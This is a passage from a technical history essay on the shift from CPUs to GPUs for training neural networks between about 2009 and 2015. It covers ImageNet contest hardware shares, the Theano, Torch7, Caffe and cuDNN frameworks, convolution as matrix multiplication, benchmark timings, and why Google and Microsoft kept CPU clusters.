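Both counts suggest that by 2014 almost all leading researchers in the field trained on GPUs, but the team that won that year's classification task used CPUs. Its model, GoogLeNet, entered by Google researchers and two university colleagues, had a top-5 error of 6.67%, compared with 7.3% for the runner-up from Oxford. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) write in *Going deeper with convolutions* that they trained it with a "CPU based implementation only", on DistBelief, Google's system for spreading training over many machines.

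NVIDIA's post gives a different account, saying that in 2014 the Google team trained a 22-layer network, GoogLeNet, within a week on a small number of high-end GPUs. It also lists Google among the teams that won tasks using GPUs. Szegedy and colleagues trained the network themselves, so their paper is the better source. The mistake almost certainly comes from a passage in that paper. Right after mentioning CPUs, Szegedy and colleagues estimate that a few high-end GPUs could have trained the network within a week, with memory as the main limit, and the post seems to present this estimate as something that happened.

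The estimate is reasonable. GoogLeNet needs about 1.5 billion multiply-and-add steps per image in the forward pass, twice as many as AlexNet. Krizhevsky's 2014 program trained a variant of AlexNet on one K20 in 98 hours, using 90 passes through the data. At the same efficiency, GoogLeNet would have taken about eight and a half days for 90 passes on one K20, or a little over two days on four. Szegedy and colleagues don't say how many passes they used, and more passes could easily have extended the training to a week.

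The same 90 passes required nearly a quintillion operations, counting multiplications and additions separately. At its best speed in matrix multiplication, the Core i7-960 that Intel tested would have needed about four months to do them. Training one network in a week would have taken 17 of these chips working together with no loss of speed, and the winning entry averaged seven networks. A university group would have struggled to assemble that many chips, but Google had the machines.

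GoogLeNet's design may have helped too. The network has only about 6.8 million weights, a ninth as many as AlexNet, although the paper says a twelfth. A full set of gradients therefore takes up 27 megabytes instead of about 240, so copies of the network on different machines can stay synchronized while exchanging much less data. The paper does not give this as a reason for the design, which it explains by the need to run the network on devices with little computing power and memory.

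The researchers clearly knew about GPUs. In their acknowledgements, they thank the DistBelief team for its support, and the people they name include Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever of the AlexNet team.

One CPU team changes the 2014 share only slightly, but the change matters near the threshold. Milakov could plausibly have arrived at 95% in two ways. He may have counted 21 of the 22 classification teams as GPU users, including Google by mistake, as his company did a year later. In that case the correct share was at most 20 of 22, or 91%. Or he may have known that GoogLeNet was trained on CPUs and left out a team called UI, which gave no description and had an error rate of 99.5%, the rate expected from five random guesses among 1,000 classes. Then the share was 20 of 21, or 95%.

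Either way, GPU use among the classification teams passed 90% in 2014, as long as no other team used only CPUs. One more CPU-only team would lower the first figure to 86% and leave the second just above 90%. GoogLeNet's contest description does not mention hardware, so someone counting from the contest descriptions could not have noticed this case, and there could be others like it.

### Two things spreading at once

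The contest figures don't show whether teams were changing their hardware or their method. The organisers' lists allow a comparison because most teams described their method, even when they left out the hardware. The table covers the classification task, and its 2014 row includes only teams that used no images beyond those supplied.

| Contest | Teams | Teams using neural networks | GPU share given by Milakov |
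|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 6 | 1 (17%) | 15% |
| 2013 | 18 | 15 or 16 (83% or 89%) | 83% |
| 2014 | 22 | 21 (95%) | 95% |

Twelve of the 2013 teams describe a convolutional network. Three others almost certainly used one, judging by the names of their methods or by the teams' other work. One team's description is too vague to classify, and the remaining two teams, MIL and QuantumLeap, used hand-designed features. The 2014 figure involves a few similar judgements and excludes only UI.

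The columns match so closely that Milakov may have assumed that every team with a convolutional network used GPUs. His slides don't show whether he did. If he did, the GPU share is just the share of teams using neural networks, and the 10–90 time of 1.9 years describes how quickly contest teams adopted neural networks.

Even if he counted the hardware itself, the conclusion is nearly the same. The share of all teams that use GPUs, *G*, depends on three other shares:

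*G* = *N* × *g* + (1 − *N*) × *h*

*N* is the share of teams that use neural networks, *g* is the share of those teams that use GPUs, and *h* is the share of the remaining teams that use GPUs. *G* is the share of all teams that use GPUs. In 2012, only one team in six used neural networks. It trained on GPUs, so *g* was 100%, and *h* was apparently zero, which makes *G* 17%. In 2014, 21 of 22 teams used neural networks. If GoogLeNet was the only network trained on CPUs, *g* was 20 of 21, or 95%, and *G* was 91%.

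If *g* had stayed at 100%, *G* would have reached 95%. If *N* had stayed at one in six while *g* changed as it did, *G* would have been 16%. All of the growth in *G* came from *N*, and *g* fell slightly. This is an extreme case of joint adoption. The contest provides no evidence that teams with neural networks moved from CPUs to GPUs during these years, because the only team with a neural network in 2012 was already using GPUs.

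Some teams that didn't use neural networks used GPUs, so *h* is not exactly zero. GPU_UCLA's detector, for example, used CUDA and took about a second per image for each class of object. But there were too few such teams to affect the total much.

Three groups entered all three contests, and their results show the change within individual groups. The figures are each group's lowest top-5 error on the classification task.

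| Group | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford (VGG) | 27.0%, hand-designed features | 15.2%, a network combined with hand-designed features | 7.3%, networks |
| Amsterdam | 29.6%, hand-designed features | 14.3%, with networks | 12.1%, networks |
| Tokyo (ISI, later MIL) | 26.2%, hand-designed features | 24.4%, hand-designed features | 18.3%, networks and an older method combined |

The Tokyo group finished second to SuperVision in 2012. Several of the same people entered again in 2013 with much the same approach and lowered their error by less than two percentage points, while Clarifai won with an error of 11.2%. The 2014 entry under the same team name used a convolutional network. Oxford tried both methods in 2013. Its version of the older approach had an error of 23.1% on its own, and its single convolutional network had 17.7%.

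In the year the Amsterdam team took up networks for classification, it still used an older method for object detection. It won 130 of the 200 categories in the contest's new detection task, according to ceessnoek.info's *UvA-Euvision Team Presents at ImageNet Workshop*. Szegedy and colleagues list its detection method as Fisher vectors, a way of summarising hand-designed features.

The teams using older methods stayed with CPUs because CPUs suited those methods. One of the 2012 teams, from Jena, reported that its linear classifier trained in under four hours for a task with 20,500 images, although it needed 70 gigabytes of memory. A GPU of the time had a few gigabytes.

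Most of the growth came from new teams. Of the 24 teams in 2013, about 20 had no obvious counterpart among the seven of 2012, and most of the newcomers used convolutional networks. AlexNet's result had drawn them in, or at least shown them which method to use. The rise from one GPU user in seven teams to 20 in 24 could therefore have happened without any group replacing its hardware.

Some newcomers did not train a full network. In 2013 a team from NEC and the University of Missouri added features from a publicly available network to its object detector, and in 2014 the team MPG_UT relied on ready-made networks. Milakov also describes a 2014 contest to tell dogs from cats, whose winner retrained only the last layer of a network already trained on ImageNet. Retraining one layer takes a small fraction of the computation of training a full network, and an ordinary CPU could do it. Such teams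 belong in *N*, but it isn't clear whether they should count for or against GPUs.

### Measuring the change of hardware alone

Measuring how fast GPUs replaced CPUs requires following people who already trained neural networks on CPUs. Suppose ten groups trained networks on CPUs in 2009 and five of them had moved to GPUs by 2014, while 90 new groups had started with GPUs. Then 95 of 100 groups would be using GPUs in 2014, which is near-universal adoption by the definition used here, even though half of the original groups had not moved.

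A proper count would therefore start with a fixed list, such as every group that published results from a trained network between 2006 and 2008, and record the hardware each group used to train its main network in each later year. The 10–90 time would then refer to the same groups throughout, with newcomers in a separate column. Groups that gave up neural networks would also need their own column, because dropping them would raise the GPU share if CPU users were more likely to give up.

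Missing information would make it hard to count GPU users. Of the 240 works in Ben-Nun and Hoefler's survey, 93 had no experiments or no hardware details. Researchers who didn't mention a GPU may have used a CPU, but four of the 2013 contest teams described large convolutional networks without naming any hardware, and it would be a mistake to count them as CPU users. Someone would probably have to ask the researchers or look at their code to find out what they used.

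The count should also record the size of each network, because a group might train its small networks on a CPU and its large ones on a GPU. The GPU share then depends on whether one counts groups, training runs or arithmetic. It would be much higher by arithmetic, since training one network like AlexNet takes as much computation as training a great many small ones. The count should separately record the hardware used to run the finished network, since a group could train on a GPU and run the result on CPUs, as Microsoft did with its speech recogniser.

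Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers used GPUs by a given date. The groups in Toronto, in Lugano and at Microsoft moved to GPUs before the Stanford timings or within about a year of them. But these groups are a biased sample, because they are known today largely for their work with GPUs. A group that trained small networks on a CPU until 2014 would be much harder to find in the record.

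## Frameworks and cuDNN

In 2009, a researcher who wanted to train a network on a GPU had to write the GPU routines or borrow someone else's. By 2014, switching training from the CPU to the GPU could take one changed line in a settings file. Most of the difference came from frameworks, which let researchers describe a network and then train it with shared routines that a few specialists had written.

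### Theano and Torch7

A group at the Université de Montréal that included Yoshua Bengio started building Theano in January 2008. In *Theano*, Bergstra, Breuleux and colleagues (2010) explain the library using a simple classifier with one list of weights, *w*. The user writes formulas in Python, with symbols standing for the inputs and the right answers. One line defines the prediction, another defines the error, and a third asks for the gradient, which Theano derives by working backwards through the other formulas. The user then asks for a training function that replaces *w* with *w* − 0.1 × the gradient.

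Before calculating anything, Theano simplified the user's formulas, translated them into C++ for the CPU or CUDA for the GPU, and compiled the result. Users wrote the same formulas for either processor. In 2010 about 90% of the operations on arrays of 32-bit numbers had a GPU version. Theano also saved users from working out gradients by hand, which was slow and easy to get wrong, but this helped people with CPUs just as much.

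Bergstra and colleagues reported that Theano on a GPU was between 6.5 and 44 times faster than the alternatives. The 44x figure is relative to Torch 5, an older CPU library whose designer told them he had aimed for flexibility instead of speed. The 6.5x figure appears to be relative to GPUmat, an add-on that runs Matlab code on a GPU, so it doesn't measure a speedup over CPUs. When the group ran the same Theano formulas on a CPU and a GPU, the GPU was 5.8 times faster for a fully connected network and 4.9 times faster for a convolutional one.

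Even these speedups overstate the GPU's advantage, because the CPU program used one core of a dual-core chip and 64-bit numbers, while the GPU program used 32-bit numbers. A CPU's vector instructions handle twice as many 32-bit numbers as 64-bit numbers at a time, so the 5.8x speedup might have been closer to 3x if both programs had used 32-bit numbers. On the other hand, the fully connected network had only about 400,000 weights, and GPUs usually did better with larger matrices.

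The next year a second framework, *Torch7* (Collobert, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet, 2011), offered an even simpler way to switch. It is built around the tensor, an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. Users write in Lua, a small scripting language, and call the function "cuda" to copy a tensor to the graphics card. The GPU then carries out every operation on that tensor until the user copies it back. Users build networks by stacking ready-made layers.

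Collobert and two colleagues wrote that programming in CUDA was simpler than they had expected. Once they understood its memory and thread blocks, their convolution ran at about 200 billion operations a second on a GTX 580, the card later used to train AlexNet. This is some evidence against the idea that CUDA kept people away from GPUs, though all three were already writing fast numerical libraries and most researchers were not.

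In Torch7's benchmarks on a machine with a four-core Core i7 950 and a GTX 460, a mid-range card, only the largest networks gained from the GPU. Torch7 could not yet run convolutions on a batch of images on the GPU, so the comparison is incomplete for convolutional networks, which mattered most later. But a researcher with a small network in 2011 could reasonably have tried Torch7 and stayed with the CPU.

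Bastien, Lamblin and colleagues of the Theano group admit in *Theano* (2012) that they had done little for multi-core CPUs because they had concentrated on GPUs and automatic simplification. Until they added parallel convolution, only operations that called a parallel BLAS library used more than one core. By 2012 Google, Yahoo! and several start-ups were using Theano, and NEC was using Torch7.

### Caffe

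Users of both frameworks still had to write code. Yangqing Jia, a graduate student at Berkeley, and his colleagues released Caffe in late 2013 for people who wanted to train or use convolutional networks without writing code. Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014) complain in *Caffe* that reproducing a published network could take an engineer months, even when its inventors had released the trained weights.

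A Caffe user describes a network in a text file. Each entry gives a layer's name, its type, the layer that feeds it, and settings such as the number and size of its filters. A second file specifies the rule for the step size and the number of updates. The user selects CPU or GPU with another setting. Every layer has a routine for each processor, and the developers wrote tests to check that both give the same results, so a network description written on a laptop also works on a machine with a graphics card.

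Krizhevsky's *cuda-convnet* had also used text files, but it had no CPU mode, and Jia and colleagues list it as discontinued. Caffe also came with trained networks, including a version of AlexNet, and the recipes for training them. Users could briefly retrain these networks for new tasks. Jia and colleagues note that once a network is trained, it can run in CPU mode without special hardware. In its first six months Caffe had users in speech recognition, robotics, neuroscience and astronomy as well as in vision, and some of them must have used neural networks without owning a GPU.

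### Convolution as one matrix multiplication

Caffe's developers rearranged each convolution into a matrix multiplication, as Chellapilla, Puri and Simard had done in 2006, and passed it to a tuned BLAS library, so they did not have to write a fast convolution routine from scratch.

A 2 by 2 filter fits on a picture of 3 by 3 pixels in four positions. At each position, the program copies the four pixels under the filter into a column.

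| Pixel under the filter | Position 1, top left | Position 2, top right | Position 3, bottom left | Position 4, bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Upper right | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Lower left | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Lower right | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

It then writes each filter as a row of four weights in the same order. Suppose filter A has the weights 1, 0, 0, 1 and filter B has 0, 1, 0, 1. Multiplying the two rows by the four columns gives all the outputs at once.

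| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 1 + 5 = 6 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 4 + 8 = 12 | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| Filter B | 2 + 5 = 7 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 5 + 8 = 13 | 6 + 9 = 15 |

The multiplication gives the same sums as sliding each filter across the picture. A colour picture makes the columns three times as long, and a batch of pictures adds more columns, but it is still one multiplication. Multiplying large matrices suits a GPU because it takes a lot of arithmetic for each number read from memory. The method also performs steadily across a network. Early layers tend to have few input channels and large filters, while later layers have many channels and small filters, so the column length, which is the number of input channels times the filter area, stays fairly large throughout.

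The matrix of columns takes more memory than the picture, 16 numbers instead of nine, because it repeats some pixels. The middle pixel, 5, appears in all four columns. A pixel can appear once for every weight in the filter, so a 9-by-9 filter can need 81 copies of a single pixel.

*cuDNN* (Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) lists a test layer that applies 9-by-9 filters to 128 images, each with 96 channels of 64 by 64 numbers. At four bytes a number, the input fills about 200 megabytes. Computing the layer as one matrix multiplication would require a matrix of columns of about 12.5 gigabytes, more than the whole memory of the Tesla K40 card they used. Some programs therefore build the matrix for one image at a time, which takes about 100 megabytes. The GPU then does 128 smaller multiplications, which may not be large enough to keep its cores busy.

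### NVIDIA's library

NVIDIA announced cuDNN, a library of GPU routines for neural networks, on 8 September 2014. InfoQ's *Nvidia Introduces cuDNN, a CUDA-based library for Deep Neural Networks* reports that Yann LeCun welcomed the library on Facebook and wrote that he and others had been talking to the company's managers and engineers about convolutional networks for some time. Five NVIDIA engineers wrote the cuDNN paper with Bryan Catanzaro of Baidu, who had worked on the 2008 GPU program for support vector machines, and Evan Shelhamer of the Caffe team.

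NVIDIA built cuDNN because every framework had its own GPU routines, and developers had to retune them for each new generation of cards. BLAS had solved the same problem for matrix operations decades earlier. cuDNN supplies convolution, pooling, the functions commonly applied to a weighted sum (such as the sigmoid and AlexNet's max(0, *x*)), and softmax, which turns a network's final outputs into probabilities. Each has a forward-pass and a backward-pass version. Frameworks still call NVIDIA's matrix library for fully connected layers.

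Chetlur and colleagues kept the matrix method but did not store the matrix of columns in the card's main memory. NVIDIA's matrix routine already worked on small blocks. It copies a block of each matrix into fast memory on the chip and fetches the next blocks while it multiplies the current ones, so the cores rarely wait. cuDNN's convolution works the same way, except that for each block of the large matrix, it first works out which pixels of the original images belong there, then copies them straight into the fast memory. The duplicate pixels exist only while the chip needs them. Finding the right pixels would take many integer divisions, which are slow on a GPU, so the routine uses multiplications and shifts instead.

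cuDNN's developers rejected two other methods for computing convolutions. The Fourier transform reduces the arithmetic, but it needs filters padded to the size of the image, which uses a lot of memory when the filters are small, and it wastes work when the filter moves several pixels at a time. Direct convolution, as in Krizhevsky's newer package *cuda-convnet2*, can be very fast but needs many special versions for different layer shapes. In the developers' tests on the K40, cuDNN ran between 0.8 and 2.25 times as fast as *cuda-convnet2*, with its largest lead on small batches.

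cuDNN used only 23% to 35% of the K40's theoretical peak, so there was plenty left to improve. The tuning also carried over to newer cards. On a GTX 980, whose peak was 15% higher than the K40's, the same five test layers ran 1.5 to 1.9 times faster, and users had to change nothing.

### What cuDNN added

When Chetlur and colleagues added cuDNN to Caffe, the reference ImageNet network trained 36% faster on a K40. This cut training time by about 26%, so a five-day run would have taken a little under four days. Their paper gives the times for 200 updates in seconds, which would mean 24 minutes per update, so they must have meant milliseconds. The speedup is the same in either unit.

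NVIDIA advertised larger speedups. Its *U.C. Berkeley Researchers Integrate New Software into Caffe* (2014) promised training "up to 10x" faster than on CPUs alone, and its technical post claimed "more than" 10x for Caffe on a K40 compared with an Intel Ivy Bridge CPU. Most of that speedup came from the GPU. If cuDNN contributed the 36%, Caffe without it was already more than seven times faster on the K40 than on the CPU.

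InfoQ reported that Jia, who created Caffe, thought NVIDIA had slightly overstated the speedup because Caffe's ordinary CPU code relied on multi-core BLAS libraries that seemed to leave some of the CPU's power unused. He said that "CPU is not that bad," though he still thought GPUs were faster and better value.

Some GPU users were instead disappointed by cuDNN's speed. Eugenio Culurciello, founder of the start-up TeraDeep, wrote that *cuda-convnet2* and Theano's Fourier routines were both faster than cuDNN. Jonathan Tompson, a doctoral student at New York University who trained on very large images, found that cuDNN slowed his network down.

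### The same card with better software

Soumith Chintala tested such claims in public with *convnet-benchmarks* (2014), a set of timings for convolution libraries that he updated as new versions came out. The table gives the time in milliseconds for one forward and backward pass on a Titan X card from 2015. The Oxford network is a smaller relative of the one that came second in the 2014 contest.

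| Convolution routines | AlexNet variant, 128 images | Oxford network, 64 images |
|---|---|---|
| Torch7's own | 342 | 1,105 |
| Caffe's own | 324 | 1,068 |
| cuDNN, second release | 231 | 1,099 |
| *cuda-convnet2* | 177 | 1,229 |
| Facebook's, with the Fourier transform | 104 | 1,092 |
| cuDNN, fourth release | 81 | 529 |

The fourth release of cuDNN probably dates from 2016, so Facebook's routines are a better guide to speeds in 2015. They trained the AlexNet variant about three times as fast as Caffe's code on the same card, and the fourth release was four times as fast as Caffe's code. The fourth release also doubled the speed of the Oxford network, which has only small filters, but none of the other alternatives made that network faster.

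In its 2015 announcement, NVIDIA said that Caffe ran 80% faster with the second release than with its old GPU code, and nearly 20 times faster than on a 16-core CPU. Chintala's timings show a smaller gain, 40%, for AlexNet and none for the Oxford network. The second release also let users choose a faster method that needed extra memory, including memory for the full matrix of columns that the first release had been designed to avoid.

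Chintala's April 2015 tests of five single layers include the original *cuda-convnet*, most of which Krizhevsky had written by 2012. *cuda-convnet* took 1,077 milliseconds, compared with 1,019 for cuDNN's second release and 1,231 for Caffe. So code from AlexNet's time was still competitive three years later, for the layer shapes it could handle. cuDNN mainly made this speed available to people who could not have written or installed Krizhevsky's routines.

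Bad software could cancel a GPU's speed advantage. On an older card, the Titan Black, Theano's original convolution routine took 70,774 milliseconds for the five layers, nearly all of it in the backward pass, while its experimental Fourier version took 1,178. This 60x gap is larger than any speedup between well-programmed CPUs and GPUs in those years. Theano users could avoid the slow routine by calling *cuda-convnet* through an add-on.

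In *Comparative Study of Deep Learning Software Frameworks* (2015), Bahrampour, Ramakrishnan and colleagues at Bosch timed a version of AlexNet in Torch on a six-core Xeon CPU and a Titan X GPU in the same machine. They tested the GPU with three sets of routines.

| Torch program | Milliseconds for 256 images | Speedup over the CPU |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, 12 threads | 8,421 | 1x |
| GPU, Torch's own routines | 916 | 9x |
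| GPU, cuDNN's third release | 406 | 21x |
| GPU, Facebook's routines | 286 | 29x |

The CPU version kept AlexNet's split into two halves, which reduces the arithmetic, while the GPU versions did not, so the true speedups were somewhat higher. Better GPU software tripled the speedup on the same hardware. It also made GPUs worthwhile for small networks. In 2011, Collobert and colleagues had seen a benefit only for large networks, but Bahrampour and colleagues found that the fastest GPU program they tried ran a simple digit recogniser about 12 times faster than the fastest CPU program.

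### Which came first

The contest shares worked out by Nvidia's Milakov can be set beside the software that was public when the teams trained their networks.

| Contest | Share of teams using GPUs | Software already public |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15% | Theano, *cuda-convnet*, Torch7 |
| 2013 | 83% | Theano, *cuda-convnet*, Torch7 |
| 2014 | 95% | The same three and Caffe |

cuDNN can't have caused any of this. NVIDIA's announcement of the library already reported that at least 90% of the 2014 teams used GPUs, and no team could have trained with software released after the contest. (The press release credits GPUs to three of the four winners, which suggests that someone at NVIDIA knew that Google had trained on CPUs.) A 36% gain would hardly have changed anyone's mind in any case, when a GPU already offered a speedup of about 10x.

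Caffe also came too late for the first wave, since it became public at about the time the 2013 contest ended. The other three packages were public before the 2012 contest and were still the main choices a year later. Each improved during that year, but not nearly enough to explain the jump. AlexNet's 2012 win explains it much better.

The early frameworks still mattered, because people persuaded by AlexNet needed something to start from if they wanted to copy it within a year. Clarifai and the other newcomers of 2013 might have managed with their own code, as Cireşan's group had, but some of the smaller teams probably would not have. How many teams depended on public software is unknown, because most did not name what they used.

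The frameworks had their larger effect after 2013, outside the contest. In February 2016 Caffe's online discussion group had 4,220 members, Theano's had 2,827 and Torch's had 1,874, according to Bahrampour and colleagues. Many members no doubt joined more than one group or never trained anything, but even a tenth of them would far outnumber the people who had written their own GPU routines. Bahrampour and colleagues also write, without giving a count, that "almost every group" training deep networks used GPUs by then, and they do not limit the claim to contest teams.

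The choice of framework also affected how large the speedup looked to these new users. In the Bosch group's Caffe tests, processing 256 images through AlexNet took 43,152 milliseconds on the CPU and 422 on the GPU with cuDNN, a speedup of 102x. Torch was about five times faster than Caffe on the same CPU, though partly because its version of the network left out a normalisation step. Part of the 102x speedup therefore came from Caffe's slow CPU code.

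## Lock-in: what kept people on CPUs

By 2014 a researcher could move training from a CPU to a GPU by changing one line in a settings file, yet Google and Microsoft still trained some of their largest networks on clusters of CPU servers. One possible explanation is lock-in, where the money or work needed to switch keeps a group on CPUs even though it would buy GPUs if it were starting from nothing. A group that would buy CPUs again, because its network trains in ten minutes or does not fit on a graphics card, is not locked in.

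The cost of switching to GPUs came from existing code, skills, installed machines and purchasing rules. Hardly anyone recorded this cost, so these estimates are rough.

| Part | University group | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Existing code | Weeks or months of rewriting before 2011, days once public packages existed | A training system written for hundreds or thousands of CPU machines |
| Skills | One student willing to learn CUDA | Engineers who knew clusters well and GPUs less well |
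| Installed machines | None lost, since the card went into a PC that kept its CPU | Thousands of servers already paid for, mostly without GPUs |
| Purchasing rules | A few hundred dollars | A new type of server, with its own power and cooling |

### A university group

For a university group, the main obstacle to switching was rewriting its code, and whether that was worthwhile depended on how long its training runs took. Suppose a student needed eight weeks to rewrite a program for a GPU that then ran it ten times faster. If a run took two weeks on the CPU, the student would make up the eight weeks by the fifth run. If a run took an hour, the student would save 54 minutes each time and need about 1,500 runs to make up the same time. People with small networks had good reason to stay on CPUs until frameworks removed most of the rewriting.

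The cards were affordable, but the skills to program them were hard to acquire. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, write that fast GPU code was increasingly difficult to produce without expert knowledge of each generation of cards. Although they were experts, their own routine for one unusual type of layer ran at 300 billion operations a second on cards capable of more than a trillion. Collobert and his colleagues, who wrote Torch7, had found CUDA easier than they expected, but they were programming ordinary convolutions. Only a few people had to learn these skills, because the rest could use their routines.

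GPU hardware was cheap. A GTX 680, a fast card in 2012, cost a little over $400, according to SlashGear's *NVIDIA GPU neural network makes Google's cat-spotter look dumb*. A PC with a GPU still used its CPU for work such as preparing AlexNet's training images.

Vision groups that took up neural networks had to abandon most of their old code whether they used CPUs or GPUs, and newcomers to the ImageNet contest had no old code to replace. Only the few groups that already trained large networks on CPUs had to rewrite code specifically to move to GPUs. Within months, a speedup of 10x to 20x would have saved them more time than the rewriting took.

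### DistBelief and the 16,000-core network

Google built DistBelief, the system that later trained GoogLeNet, to spread one network over many CPU servers. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) described the system and gave a technical reason for using CPUs. The paper accepted that GPUs had made it practical to train networks of modest size. But it said the speedup was small when a network did not fit in the card's memory, usually less than 6 gigabytes, because transfers between the card and the rest of the computer were slow. A billion weights take up 4 gigabytes, and their gradients take up another 4.

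DistBelief combined model parallelism, which AlexNet also used, with data parallelism. It trained several copies of a network at once, each spread over several machines. Before each small batch, a copy fetched the latest weights from a group of machines called parameter servers, then computed its gradients and sent them back without waiting for the other copies. By then other copies had usually changed the weights, so the gradients were slightly out of date. Dean and colleagues admit that there was little theory to show this was safe, but they found that it worked remarkably well.

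It worked better when each weight had its own step size:

*ε* = *γ* / √(sum of the squares of that weight's past gradients)

Here *γ* is a constant. A weight with a history of large gradients takes small steps, which probably reduces the errors from stale gradients. The method suited Google's data centres because machines in a large shared cluster often break down or become unavailable, and a slow or broken machine held up only its own copy of the model.

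Splitting a network across machines was inefficient. A speech network with 42 million weights ran fastest on eight machines, at 2.2 times the speed of one, so each machine did roughly a quarter of the work it could do alone. Adding more machines slowed the network down. An image network with 1.7 billion weights ran a little over 12 times as fast on 81 machines as on one, so each machine did about 15% of the work it could do alone.

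Dean and colleagues compared DistBelief with a GPU on the speech network and reported that their cluster reached the same accuracy in less than a tenth of the time. They wanted the best result in the least time, "regardless of resource requirements", and their fastest run trained 200 copies of the network at once. If each copy used eight machines, as in their single-copy run, the cluster used 1,600 machines, or about 160 to match the speed of one GPU. The machines may have used only a few of their cores, so the figure is a poor measure of CPUs as chips, but anyone who had to pay for the machines would have chosen the GPU for this network.

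Google had the skills to use GPUs. Dean's team ran the GPU comparison in CUDA, and two of its members, Andrew Senior and Mark Mao, had co-written the 2011 study of CPU and GPU speeds for speech recognition.

The best-known network trained on DistBelief learned to detect cats. Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained it on 10 million unlabeled 200-by-200-pixel frames, each from a different YouTube video (*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, 2011). The nine-layer network had a billion weights and learned to reproduce its input from a compressed description. One copy used 169 machines with 16 cores each. Five copies and the parameter servers ran for three days on 1,000 machines, or 16,000 cores.

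After training without labels, one of the network's outputs separated faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". Other outputs responded to cats and human bodies. After further training with labels, the network correctly classified 15.8% of test images among ImageNet's 22,000 categories, compared with about 9% for the best earlier result.

Google's network was too big for a graphics card largely because Le and colleagues gave every position in the image its own weights. They wanted the network to learn to ignore changes other than a shift in position. With filters shared across the image, it could have done a similar amount of arithmetic with a tiny fraction of the weights. AlexNet's five convolutional layers share their filters this way, so they have only 2.3 million weights in total. AlexNet reached its results in the same year and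 was less constrained by memory.

### The same experiment on three GPU servers

Coates and colleagues at Stanford and Nvidia repeated the experiment with GPUs in 2013. One of them, Andrew Ng, had co-written the 2009 Stanford timing paper and both Google papers. He had used GPUs at Stanford and CPUs at Google, apparently because those were the machines available at each place.

Coates and colleagues had a cluster of 16 servers, each with two quad-core CPUs and four 4-gigabyte GTX 680 cards. Their first problem was the traffic between servers. A network of 250 million weights takes up a gigabyte, and copying it over an ordinary office network would take at least eight seconds, while a GPU could compute the gradient for one image in milliseconds. They bought Infiniband, a fast connection developed for supercomputers, which could carry 56 gigabits a second and would move the same gigabyte in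 about 0.14 seconds.

They then divided the work so that the GPUs exchanged little data. Each GPU handled one tile of the image and the outputs computed from it, and fetched only the strip of inputs along the border from its neighbours. All the GPUs worked on the same batch at the same time, so no gradients were out of date.

In Google's design, the table of weights is mostly zeros, because each output depends on one small window of the image. GPU routines handle such tables badly. To speed up the arithmetic, Coates and colleagues changed the network by grouping the outputs into blocks that share a window, which turns each block into an ordinary matrix multiplication. The three main routines then ran at 702 to 885 billion operations a second on a GTX 680, compared with 1,080 billion for a plain matrix product.

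| Network | Machines | Processors that trained it | Weights | Time | Accuracy of best face detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's | 1,000 | 16,000 CPU cores | 1 billion | 3 days | 81.7% |
| Stanford's smaller one | 3 | 12 GPUs | 1.8 billion | About 2 days | 88.2% |
| Stanford's larger one | 16 | 64 GPUs | 11.2 billion | About 3 days | 86.5% |

Stanford's larger network was no better at finding faces than the smaller one, and worse at finding cats (69.4% against 73.0%). Coates and colleagues acknowledge that they had not found a way to make good use of the extra size. Their result is strong evidence that GPUs could train networks larger than a card's memory, but no evidence that such networks were worth training.

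Google's system cost far more than Stanford's, though the published figures are rough. The Register (2013), citing Wired, put Google's equipment at about $1 million and Stanford's at about $20,000. The lower figure can't be for all 16 servers, because 64 cards at $400 would already cost more than $25,000. It fits the three-server version, at about $6,700 a server. Google's figure works out to $1,000 for a 16-core machine, which seems too low. Parrish, in *Nvidia GPUs Can Outperform Google Brain*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jen-Hsun Huang, later claimed that 12 GPUs did the job of Google's system for a hundredth of the cost and energy. Huang had an interest in selling GPUs, and The Register's figures imply a fiftieth of the cost.

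Google already owned the servers, so purchase price was the wrong comparison. If $1 million worth of machines last three years, using them all for three days costs about $2,700, plus electricity. A $20,000 GPU system would pay for itself only after seven or eight such runs, or later if the CPU servers would otherwise have stood idle. Installed machines lock a company in this way because each experiment is cheaper on the old hardware, even though the GPU system was far cheaper over a year of experiments.

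### Project Adam

Chilimbi, Suzue and colleagues presented Microsoft's own CPU system in *Project Adam* in October 2014, two years after AlexNet. They acknowledged that "almost all deep models are trained on GPUs" but objected, as Dean and colleagues had, that this limited a network to what fit on two to four cards in one server. They did not think the Stanford paper solved the problem. They argued that training to high accuracy meant going through huge amounts of data, which required many copies of the network, and that GPUs were so much faster than the connections between servers that the copies would either wait for one another or fall out of sync. They also pointed out that Stanford's largest networks were less accurate than its smaller ones.

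Like DistBelief, Adam trained copies of a network that shared parameter servers, but its engineers tuned it far more closely to the CPU. They split each copy over enough machines for the parts in use to fit in the fast cache, and wrote the matrix routines in assembly language. They also cut the traffic between machines. A fully connected layer with 3,000 inputs and 3,000 outputs has 9 million weights, so its weight changes come to 9 million numbers. Adam's machines instead sent the layer's inputs and errors, only 6,000 numbers per image, or 1.2 million for 200 images. The parameter servers multiplied these to get the weight changes.

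The team trained a network with 2 billion connections on ImageNet's 22,000 categories. Training took ten days on 62 machines, and the network classified 29.8% of the test images correctly, almost twice Google's 15.8%. Google had used about 2,000 machines for a week on the same task.

Chilimbi and colleagues did not time a GPU. A rough comparison is still possible, and it does not favour Adam. Their chart of training speed ends at 800 billion connections a second, with 88 training machines, so each machine trained nine billion a second at most. Krizhevsky's 2014 program trained an AlexNet variant on one K20 card at about 220 billion connections a second. At that speed, two K20 cards would have matched the 48 machines that did the actual training of Microsoft's record network. (The other 14 machines served images and stored weights.)

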